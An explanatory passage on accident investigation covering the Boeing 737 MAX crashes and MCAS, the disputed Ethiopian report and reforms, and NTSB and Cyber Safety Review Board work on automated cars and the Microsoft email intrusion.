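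### An illustrative calculation: one sensor or two

Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate invented for illustration. If MCAS depends on one sensor, the chance of a false activation in any hour is also one in 100,000. If a false activation requires two independent sensors to be wrong in the same hour, multiplying the two chances, as in the earlier fault tree example, gives one in ten billion.

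| Certification limit per flight hour | One sensor (1 in 100,000) | Two independent sensors (1 in 10 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Major: 1 in 100,000 | Just meets it | Meets it |
| Hazardous: 1 in 10 million | 100 times too frequent | Meets it |
| Catastrophic: 1 in a billion | 10,000 times too frequent | Meets it, with a tenfold margin |

With these numbers, a fleet flying a million hours a year would have about ten false activations a year with one sensor and one every 10,000 years with two. Ten a year may be tolerable if pilots correct each one in three seconds, but not if some destroy the aircraft. The single sensor was therefore acceptable only if the Major rating was right. If Boeing had rated the failure Catastrophic, US guidance would have ruled out the design however reliable the sensor was, because no single failure may prevent safe flight and landing.

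The table gives the limits generally used in the industry. KNKT's summary of the 1988 US guidance gives a stricter limit for Major failures, one in ten million, and a single sensor with this assumed rate would not have met it.

The calculation also treats failures as random and independent, which the Lion Air fault was not. The sensor was miscalibrated before anyone installed it and would have given wrong readings on every flight until somebody noticed. A workshop that miscalibrated one sensor could miscalibrate another. But the tests showed that the size of the error was essentially random, so two miscalibrated sensors would rarely have given matching readings, and a computer that compared them could have switched MCAS off.

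### The nine contributing factors

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, not by how much each contributed. The table groups them by kind.

| Group | Contributing factor |
|---|---|
| Design | MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which made it vulnerable to a false reading. |
| Design | The alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft. |
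| Certification | Assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but proved wrong. |
| Certification | Because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the other cockpit effects, the single sensor passed as acceptable. |
| Crew information | Manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS and too little on the use of trim. |
| Maintenance | The replacement sensor was miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and the repairer did not detect it. |
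| Maintenance | KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done the installation test properly, and the error went unnoticed. |
| Maintenance | The log did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway stabiliser procedure on the previous flight. |
| Crew action | The crew could not manage the alarms, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls, partly because of weak manual flying, checklist work and communication. |

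The alert was missing because of a software mistake. Boeing had meant it to be standard on every MAX, but the software linked it to an optional display that only about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. On flight 043, the alert would have given the captain something specific to report. It would also have directed the engineer in Jakarta to the sensor. Instead, he followed the procedure for disagreeing altitudes, which began with the air-pressure system.

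The lack of information about MCAS, which also featured in the US criminal case against Boeing, affected the log. The captain of flight 043 had experienced MCAS for several minutes but attributed its effects to another system. Lion Air's record-keeping was also poor. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, citing a leaked copy of KNKT's findings, reported that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs and that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults.

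The finding on the crew is also based on evidence from before the flight. Instructors had noted several times since 2013 that the first officer had difficulty with manual flying, checklists and situational awareness, although he had passed his most recent checks.

### Did an unranked list hide what mattered most?

When KNKT released its findings, its investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent. This is plausible for most of them. MCAS would have stayed inactive if the sensor had been calibrated correctly. If the log entry had been fuller, the Jakarta engineer might have grounded the aircraft, or the next crew might have known to disconnect the motor.

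Critics object that an unranked list makes a missing log entry look as important as a design that let one sensor repeatedly push the nose down. Press coverage on the day gives this objection some support. The Los Angeles Times blamed Boeing's design and the pilots in its headline, DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) put the design first, and Euronews (2019) reported that the aircraft crashed because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to the malfunction. KNKT's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, went further than the list, saying "Everything points back to the manufacturer", according to The Phnom Penh Post. By contrast, James Albright, a pilot who writes for the website Code7700, argues that the "blame game" may obscure the need for better pilot training.

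KNKT had good reasons not to rank the factors. Annex 13 does not require a ranking, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a bad calibration contributed more than a bad assumption. A ranking can also easily become a verdict on who was to blame. KNKT was not lenient with Boeing either, since five of the nine factors concern the aircraft's design, certification or manuals.

The nine factors overlap and differ in importance. The wrong assumptions about pilots, the approval of a single sensor and the reliance on that sensor are three stages of one decision. Comparing the flights gives some idea of which factors mattered. Flight 043 had the same aircraft, sensor and software as flight 610 and landed safely, so the actions of the crew, and perhaps the presence of a third pilot, made a difference. Less than five months after flight 610, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false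 angle-of-attack reading. It had the same version of MCAS, but a different crew, airline and sensor, and no connection with the workshop in Florida or the log in Jakarta.

The FAA made a similar distinction when it reviewed the aircraft. Its summary (FAA, 2022) lists the single sensor as safety issue 1 and the repeated MCAS commands as safety issue 2. KNKT could have separated the factors that endangered one aircraft from those that endangered every MAX, without blaming anybody.

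## Ethiopian Airlines 302, the disputed report and the reforms

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. It was the second 737 MAX crash, 132 days after the first. Boeing and the FAA had known for months that one faulty sensor could make the aircraft repeatedly push its own nose down, and they had told pilots how to respond and let the fleet keep flying.

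### What pilots learned after Lion Air

Indonesian investigators soon established that flight 610 had received false angle-of-attack data. On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing warned airlines in a bulletin that such data could make the trim system push the nose down repeatedly. It told crews to follow the existing runaway stabiliser procedure and disconnect the motor. The next day the FAA issued a legally binding emergency airworthiness directive with much the same instructions.

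Neither document named MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, says the FAA cut the name from its draft. The agency's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later said that an unfamiliar system name could have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, telling the committee that the directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not point clearly to MCAS and required no training. The symptoms also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots would take longer to recognise the problem.

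Boeing first described MCAS to all its 737 customers on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information. Most MAX pilots had never heard of it. At a tense meeting on 27 November, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix might take about six weeks. One official said a single sensor failure did not leave the aircraft without a backup, because MCAS and a trained pilot were both "part of the system".

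Boeing had evidence that this backup could fail. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement and described the result as "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents mentioned the episode, but the company told the committee it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA.

### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

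On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the MAX would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its service life if nobody corrected MCAS, based on an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). That article gives the service life as about 45 years, while the House Transportation Committee gives it as 30 and puts the predicted deaths at more than 2,900. The estimate already allowed for the emergency directive. The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

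The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so the risk of keeping the MAX in service until then could look small despite the estimate of about fifteen crashes. As a rough calculation, if 15.4 accidents are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, one happens for about every 9,350 years of aircraft service. About 300 aircraft flying for seven months add up to 175 years of service, so the chance of another MAX crash before the fix arrived would be just under 2%.

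Nearly all of this depends on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to react in time. If half failed, the expected number of crashes in those seven months would rise fifty-fold, to almost one. Two Lion Air crews had already faced the fault on successive flights. The first survived with a third pilot in the cockpit, and the second crashed. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, and the FAA was studying them only because one had ended in a crash. Still, they were a good reason to test the assumption before relying on it.

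### Why the fleet kept flying

Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA had believed the emergency directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). He also said the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. But in later written answers, he acknowledged that after the accident the FAA knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. The agency could therefore know without the final report that the hazard existed on every MAX.

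The FAA's senior safety official, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that what the agency learned about MCAS after the first crash had raised no serious red flags for him, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. Boeing and the FAA also spent much of this period checking whether the company had complied with the certification rules. In December, Boeing gave the FAA a list of analyses it had not done or updated when it made MCAS more powerful, and concluded that none of these omissions broke the rules. The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019 and reached the same conclusion in a draft it never completed.

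Both may have been right about the rules, but the aircraft was still unsafe. In the meantime, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the worldwide fleet to 387.

### Who could ground the aircraft

No international body can ground an aircraft type. The State of Registry is responsible for the airworthiness of the aircraft on its register, and any state can close its own airspace to a type. Investigators can only recommend such steps. Governments usually follow the State of Design, whose regulator certified the aircraft and has the most data on it. In March 2019, however, most of them grounded the 737 MAX or closed their airspace to it before the United States, its State of Design, acted.

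| Date in March 2019 | Who stopped MAX flights |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines, for its own fleet |
| 11 | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India, among others |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States |

On 12 March the FAA still said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It changed its position the next day, citing evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking data that showed similarities with the Lion Air flight. In its testimony to Congress two months later, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA described "data-driven" decision making as its guiding principle after both accidents.

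The other regulators had less technical information than the FAA, and some acted before anyone had read the flight recorders. They treated two crashes of a new type in five months as enough reason to ground the aircraft until somebody could explain them. The FAA first wanted evidence linking the crashes. Waiting for evidence protects airlines from needless groundings but leaves passengers exposed to the risk.

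### The six minutes of flight 302

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from the two recorders. Times are in UTC, three hours behind local time.

1. At 05:38:44, just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading began to go wrong. It soon jumped to 74.5° in less than a second, while the right sensor showed about 15°. The captain's stick shaker started and ran until near the end of the flight.
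2. The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot and succeeded on a third attempt at 05:39:23. The autopilot was also using the false data, and it lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that was far too high. It disconnected after 32 seconds.
3. At 05:40:00 the flaps were up and MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain pulled on the column with a force of about 90 pounds (41 kg), but trimmed the nose back up for only two seconds.
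4. MCAS started again at 05:40:22. The captain trimmed against it for nine seconds, and the first officer suggested disconnecting the stabiliser motor. The crew most likely did so at about 05:40:38.
5. The stabiliser was still far from its take-off position, and the engines were still at take-off thrust. The aircraft passed its maximum speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain that it was not working.
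6. Shortly after 05:43:11 the electric trim was working again, which means that the crew had reconnected the motor. MCAS acted once more at 05:43:21, for about five seconds, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

Unlike the crew of flight 610, this crew had the FAA's directive, and they took its main step, disconnecting the trim motor. They did so 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, nearly four times as long as the FAA had assumed pilots would take. The directive also noted that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before disconnecting the motor. The captain did this only in part, and at high speed the air loads on the tail can make the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn.

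### Why the sensor failed

The EAIB, Ethiopia's investigation authority, published its final report in December 2022, almost four years after the crash. According to NTSB (2023), the report concluded that electrical defects present in the aircraft since production caused the sensor's heater to fail, which led the sensor to send false values. The NTSB and France's BEA believe instead that something hit the sensor's vane, most likely a bird.

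The Ethiopian explanation rests partly on the aircraft's short history. The plane first flew on 30 October 2018, the day after the Lion Air crash. AirInsight quotes the report's finding of "unexplained electrical and electronic faults within weeks of entering service", including several that maintenance staff logged in early December. Ed Pierson, a former manager at Boeing's 737 factory, also wrote to the NTSB's chair that faulty electrical installation and testing there might have played pivotal roles in both crashes (Pierson, 2022). But the House Transportation Committee noted that Pierson knew of no specific production fault that had contributed to either crash.

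The case for a bird strike begins with the sensor's manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, which tested the sensor in a wind tunnel, modelled its behaviour and analysed the ways it could break. According to the BEA, the only scenario that could explain the data was an impact that separated the vane at its hub and tore the heater wires. The flight data are consistent with a single impact of this kind. The angle reading began to go wrong at 05:38:44, and a warning light for the anti-ice system, which includes the heater, came on about four seconds later.

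Two further points favour an impact. The heater stops ice from jamming the vane, but the airport was at about 16°C with few clouds, so a failed heater alone should not have moved the reading by 60°. Each sensor also has two separate electrical outputs, one for the stall warning computer and one for the unit that calculates speed and altitude. Both systems went wrong together on the captain's side. A broken vane would affect both, whereas an electrical cause would have to disturb two circuits at once.

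The EAIB objected that Collins had reached its answer by elimination without considering every alternative. Among the omitted alternatives, the bureau listed damaged wiring, poor grounding, electromagnetic interference and variations in the electrical supply. It said it could not verify Collins's conclusions, and complained that Collins had not examined how Boeing installed and tested the wiring. This is a reasonable criticism of the method, but it is not positive evidence that one of the omitted causes occurred.

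Investigators also searched for the vane and for a dead bird. They twice walked an area about 900 metres long beside the runway, around the point where the readings had diverged, and found neither. The NTSB answered that the search was only partial and took place a week after the accident, and that nobody had recovered the sensor, according to *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings*. The Ethiopian report itself says that airport staff remove dead animals immediately to avoid attracting scavengers. The staff said they had found no bird, but a search a week later could easily have missed one.

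An impact is the more likely explanation on this evidence, although nobody has proved it. The cause matters because a production defect could affect other aircraft from the same factory, while a bird strike can happen to any aircraft. In either case, one failed sensor should not have been able to bring the aircraft down.

### How much the crew's actions mattered

Ethiopia's statement of probable cause begins with "Repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played this role. Both foreign authorities complained mainly about what the report left out.

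The BEA was especially concerned with the 76 seconds between the first false reading and the first MCAS movement. When the stick shaker started, the procedure that pilots memorise required them to disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, and the autothrottle stayed on. Because of the false data, the autothrottle did not reduce thrust after the climb began, and the crew did not reduce it by hand. The BEA wanted these omissions added to the contributing factors, along with the captain's limited use of electric trim.

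The BEA also wanted the report to explain why the crew acted as it did. The first officer had about 300 flight hours in total and appeared overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. The BEA said that the EAIB had removed passages showing his difficulties from the published transcript. It also criticised the airline for distributing the new information about MCAS only through Logipad, an electronic document system that did not check whether pilots had read or understood it.

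Ethiopia's report has sections on crew communication, decision making and training, but according to the BEA, all of the report's contributing factors concern MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the disaster, but argues that the report did not explore useful safety lessons about pilots.

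The two sides also disagree about what the crew could have known. The report criticises Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The NTSB called this criticism misleading because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Both statements are accurate but incomplete, since an airline could receive the information without its pilots absorbing it. The BEA's point about Logipad therefore belonged in the report.

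A trained crew's failure to cope is also evidence against Boeing's assumptions about pilots, so investigators can study the crew without excusing the design. The EAIB said so little about the crew that it left out some of the strongest evidence for its own criticism of Boeing.

### Three versions and an outdated link

NTSB (2022) describes how the procedure for commenting on drafts broke down. Ethiopia sent a first draft in 2021, and the NTSB replied that the draft included too little about human factors. Ethiopia then sent a revised draft, which the NTSB also found insufficient, so it submitted longer, more detailed comments.

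The final report neither incorporated the longer comments nor appended them, although Annex 13 requires one or the other. It linked to the NTSB's earlier, outdated set. It also included significant changes that the NTSB had not seen and so could not challenge before publication. On 27 December 2022, the day it received the final report, the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself. It added a second set in January 2023, and the BEA published its own comments that month.

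Publishing the comments was the only remedy available, because Annex 13 has no appeal body to decide whether a state has treated comments fairly, and nobody can order a state to reissue its report. Readers who want both sides have to find documents on three authorities' websites, and those who download only the official report will miss the current American objections.

### The interests on each side

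The EAIB answers to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and the minister appointed the investigation committee by decree. The same government owns Ethiopian Airlines. The airline's group supplied technical advisers to the investigation and operates the airport, whose staff are responsible for keeping birds off the runway. Findings about training, the first officer or bird control would therefore have been uncomfortable for the state, and an electrical defect from the factory was the most convenient explanation.

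The United States had its own reasons to prefer a different explanation. Boeing faced lawsuits over the crash, and a production defect would have added to the problems of both Boeing and the FAA. A bird strike and a struggling crew would draw some attention away from them. Still, the NTSB had already publicly criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and it accepted the finding on MCAS.

The BEA's position is useful because France had less at stake. The BEA joined the investigation because its laboratory had read the recorders. The French company Safran makes the MAX's engines jointly with General Electric, but nobody blamed the engines. France is also home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so national interest gave the BEA little reason to shift attention from the aircraft to the crew. But the BEA worked with the NTSB and relied on the same tests by Collins, so its agreement is not fully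 independent.

The dispute continued in the press. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) quotes Jeff Guzzetti, a former US accident investigator, calling the report "deeply flawed", and includes a reply from Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister died in the crash. The technical evidence has to be judged separately from either side's interest in the outcome. On that evidence, Ethiopia was right about MCAS and probably wrong about the sensor.

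### Repairing the aircraft

The most important changes came long before the final report. In September 2019, six months into the grounding, the NTSB issued seven recommendations, all to the FAA. They focused on the assumption that pilots would diagnose a fault and respond correctly within seconds. The NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alarms a fault would set off, and to apply the same test to other airliners. It also asked for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit tools that would help crews identify the most urgent problem.

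Boeing rewrote the MCAS software, and the FAA made the changes compulsory before it let the aircraft fly again:

- MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. The difference was about 21° on the Lion Air flight and reached 59° on the Ethiopian one.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, instead of repeating every few seconds.
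- Its total movement is limited, so that pilots can always keep control by pulling on the column.
- The alert for disagreement between the sensors works on every MAX, and pilots need simulator training before they fly one.

With only two sensors, the computer can detect that one is wrong but cannot identify which. It therefore switches MCAS off, which is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without it. European regulators also pressed Boeing to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements.

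The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after twenty months. Canada and the European Union followed in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX only in January 2023. The investigations clearly influenced the redesign, but Boeing had started work on new software before the second crash. It had to complete the redesign to regulators' satisfaction before it could deliver its best-selling aircraft, which put it under more pressure than most safety recommendations do.

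### Changing the certification law

The House committee took the finding that Boeing had broken no rules as evidence that the rules needed to change, because an aircraft model that complied with them had crashed twice in five months. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The Act also gives the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf and strengthens protection for whistleblowers.

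The law is still in force, but parts of it took years to have any effect. The FAA did not issue the rule requiring manufacturers to run safety management systems until 2024. In February 2024, weeks after the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet, an expert panel that the law created reported that Boeing's staff did not consistently understand the company's safety procedures.

Congress has also relaxed one provision. The law set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify new airliners without a modern crew alerting system. Two unfinished versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were going to miss the deadline, and Congress exempted them just before it expired. In return, Boeing had to add the third source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker, and airlines would have to fit both to older MAX aircraft. Defenders of the exemption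 argued that pilots who switch between 737 models are safer with similar cockpits. Critics, including some of the victims' families, objected that Boeing was escaping a rule that its own accidents had prompted.

### Recommendations without force

The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations, a high rate for non-binding advice. But the rate shows little about how quickly recipients act, and it counts a small change to a manual the same as an expensive piece of equipment. Recipients probably reject the hardest recommendations more often than the others.

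A dispute in Congress in 2026 shows what can happen to safety recommendations. On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In March 2025 the FAA accepted the NTSB's urgent recommendation to restrict helicopter flights near the airport. In its final report, released in January 2026, the NTSB made 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and others. It called for aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft and can warn pilots about them.

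The NTSB had recommended this equipment before the accident and could now test how it would have performed. NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that, in a simulation, the jet's crew would have received a first warning 59 seconds before the collision and another at 35 seconds. Aircraft in most of this airspace already have to transmit their positions, but they do not have to be able to receive those of other aircraft.

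The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed a different bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, objected that the House bill would have the FAA write rules for "the best locator technology" instead of requiring ADS-B In, and that it exempted some business jets and small aircraft. De Vries (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* that the two chambers had left for their August recess without agreeing on a final text. By then, eighteen months after the collision, none of the 50 recommendations had become law.

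In this case the NTSB had full access to the evidence, published more than 19,000 pages of it and finished within a year. It still had to lobby Congress in public because it could not require the equipment itself. Legislators may have legitimate reasons to change what investigators propose. The NTSB does not have to pay for new equipment or weigh it against other ways of saving lives, and the owner of a small aircraft may reasonably ask whether the benefit justifies the cost.

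## No-blame investigation of automated cars and cyber incidents

Two American bodies have applied the aviation approach to other fields. The NTSB also investigates selected road crashes, now including some that involve self-driving cars. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 and modelled on the NTSB, examined computer intrusions until the government disbanded it in January 2025. Annex 13 covers neither field, so both bodies depended on American law and on the cooperation of the companies involved.

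### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The car detected the woman with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software recorded.

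| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
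| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: alarm sounds, gentle slowing planned |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but a car should also avoid bicycles and unknown objects. The greater problem was how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's previous positions with a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along its lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

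Uber's designers had also not programmed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers said they routinely met jaywalkers.

When the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, during which it gave the driver no warning. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. By the end of the delay, the car could not avoid the woman within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. By a rough calculation, the car had about 22 metres left when the delay began, and braking at the limit over that distance would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because Uber also limited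 how quickly the braking could build up.

The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have done better, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, tested the standard car on a track with a dummy and found that it either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

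The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. As with MCAS, the software followed its specification, which relied on a person to step in.

### The safety driver and the company

A camera inside the car showed that the safety driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and a video service's records showed her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

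The report also explains why a driver might stop watching. People are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. This driver had completed the route 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, which let it run more of them. Uber recorded its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in under a year. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

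The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Putting the driver first is open to the same objection as "pilot error" findings, since Uber had designed a monitoring job that people do badly. But none of the six recommendations addressed the driver's conduct. One went to Uber, and the rest to regulators and an association of state vehicle officials.

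Only one of those responsible was convicted. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Who supplied the evidence

The group that examined the software consisted of an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for the test programme and a senior adviser from Volvo, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber supplied the data and a playback of what the sensors had detected. The investigators could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recording units, but the software's classifications existed only in Uber's data. The record is damaging enough to Uber to suggest that the company did not edit it. Still, no rule specified what an automated car had to record, whereas aviation rules do so for flight recorders.

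Volvo, a Swedish company, joined the Tempe investigation directly, and the Swedish state had no role. If the accident had involved an aircraft from a Swedish manufacturer, Sweden could have appointed an accredited representative to supervise the manufacturer's staff.

The NTSB's main recommendation was that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, require companies to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary, before testing on public roads. NTSB (2019) asked for an answer within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86.

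Uber had acted sooner, stopping public testing the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later at no more than 25 mph, with a second person in the car, Volvo's braking switched on and the one-second delay removed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Tesla and Waymo

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The driver had turned on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes but leaves the driver fully responsible. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator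 to 100%.

Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on, and the data partly support his account. They show what his foot did but not why, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The agency may still examine what the driver believed the car was doing, a question the BEA could not answer about the pilots of flight 447.

The Katy investigation is less separate from blame than Annex 13 would require. Its two parties are Tesla and the county sheriff's office. KLVI's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026) reports that the driver faces a manslaughter charge and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla. The sheriff's staff provide useful local evidence, but their involvement may make the driver less candid.

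In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published details suggesting that the driver was at fault. Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024 the NTSB penalised Boeing for a similar disclosure.

The NTSB's work on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began with events in which nobody was hurt. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The car had stopped correctly, so an investigation of its software alone would have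 missed the assistant's error.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their behaviour around school buses. Talk 1370 reports that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. The agency is also investigating a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026).

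The school bus cases resemble serious incidents under Annex 13, but the NTSB's work on them is slow. The safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Meanwhile, NHTSA can press for another recall. Coglianese reported on 9 November that the regulator was reviewing whether the December fix had worked (*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete.

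### Britain's inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for statutory inspectors who will investigate incidents to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. The inspectors will have legal powers to obtain evidence, so they will not depend on companies to volunteer it.

The inspectors do not appear to have started work. Their remit covers vehicles authorised under the Act, and the government plans to bring the full authorisation system into force in the second half of 2027. It has also allowed for pilot taxi services from spring 2026, so driverless cars could be carrying passengers in Britain before the inspectors are ready.

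### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with fifteen members. Some were officials from agencies such as the Justice Department, the National Security Agency and the FBI, and others came from companies including Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers, a Homeland Security official, chaired the board. Members served part-time while keeping their other jobs, and the board could not subpoena witnesses or documents.

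The best known of its three reports, published in April 2024, concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in, so they could forge these confirmations. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and should have retired it years earlier. But it stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021, after doing so by hand contributed to an outage. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open business and government ones.

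The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In September 2023, Microsoft had publicly explained how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It corrected that statement in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. It had found no evidence for the explanation, and nobody has established how the hackers got the key.

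The report looked for organisational causes, as the NTSB had in Tempe, but its language came closer to a verdict than Annex 13 allows. Microsoft cooperated with the review, and its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate because it sells a great deal to the US government. A company with less to lose could have refused, because Congress did not give the board the limited subpoena power that Homeland Security requested in 2023.

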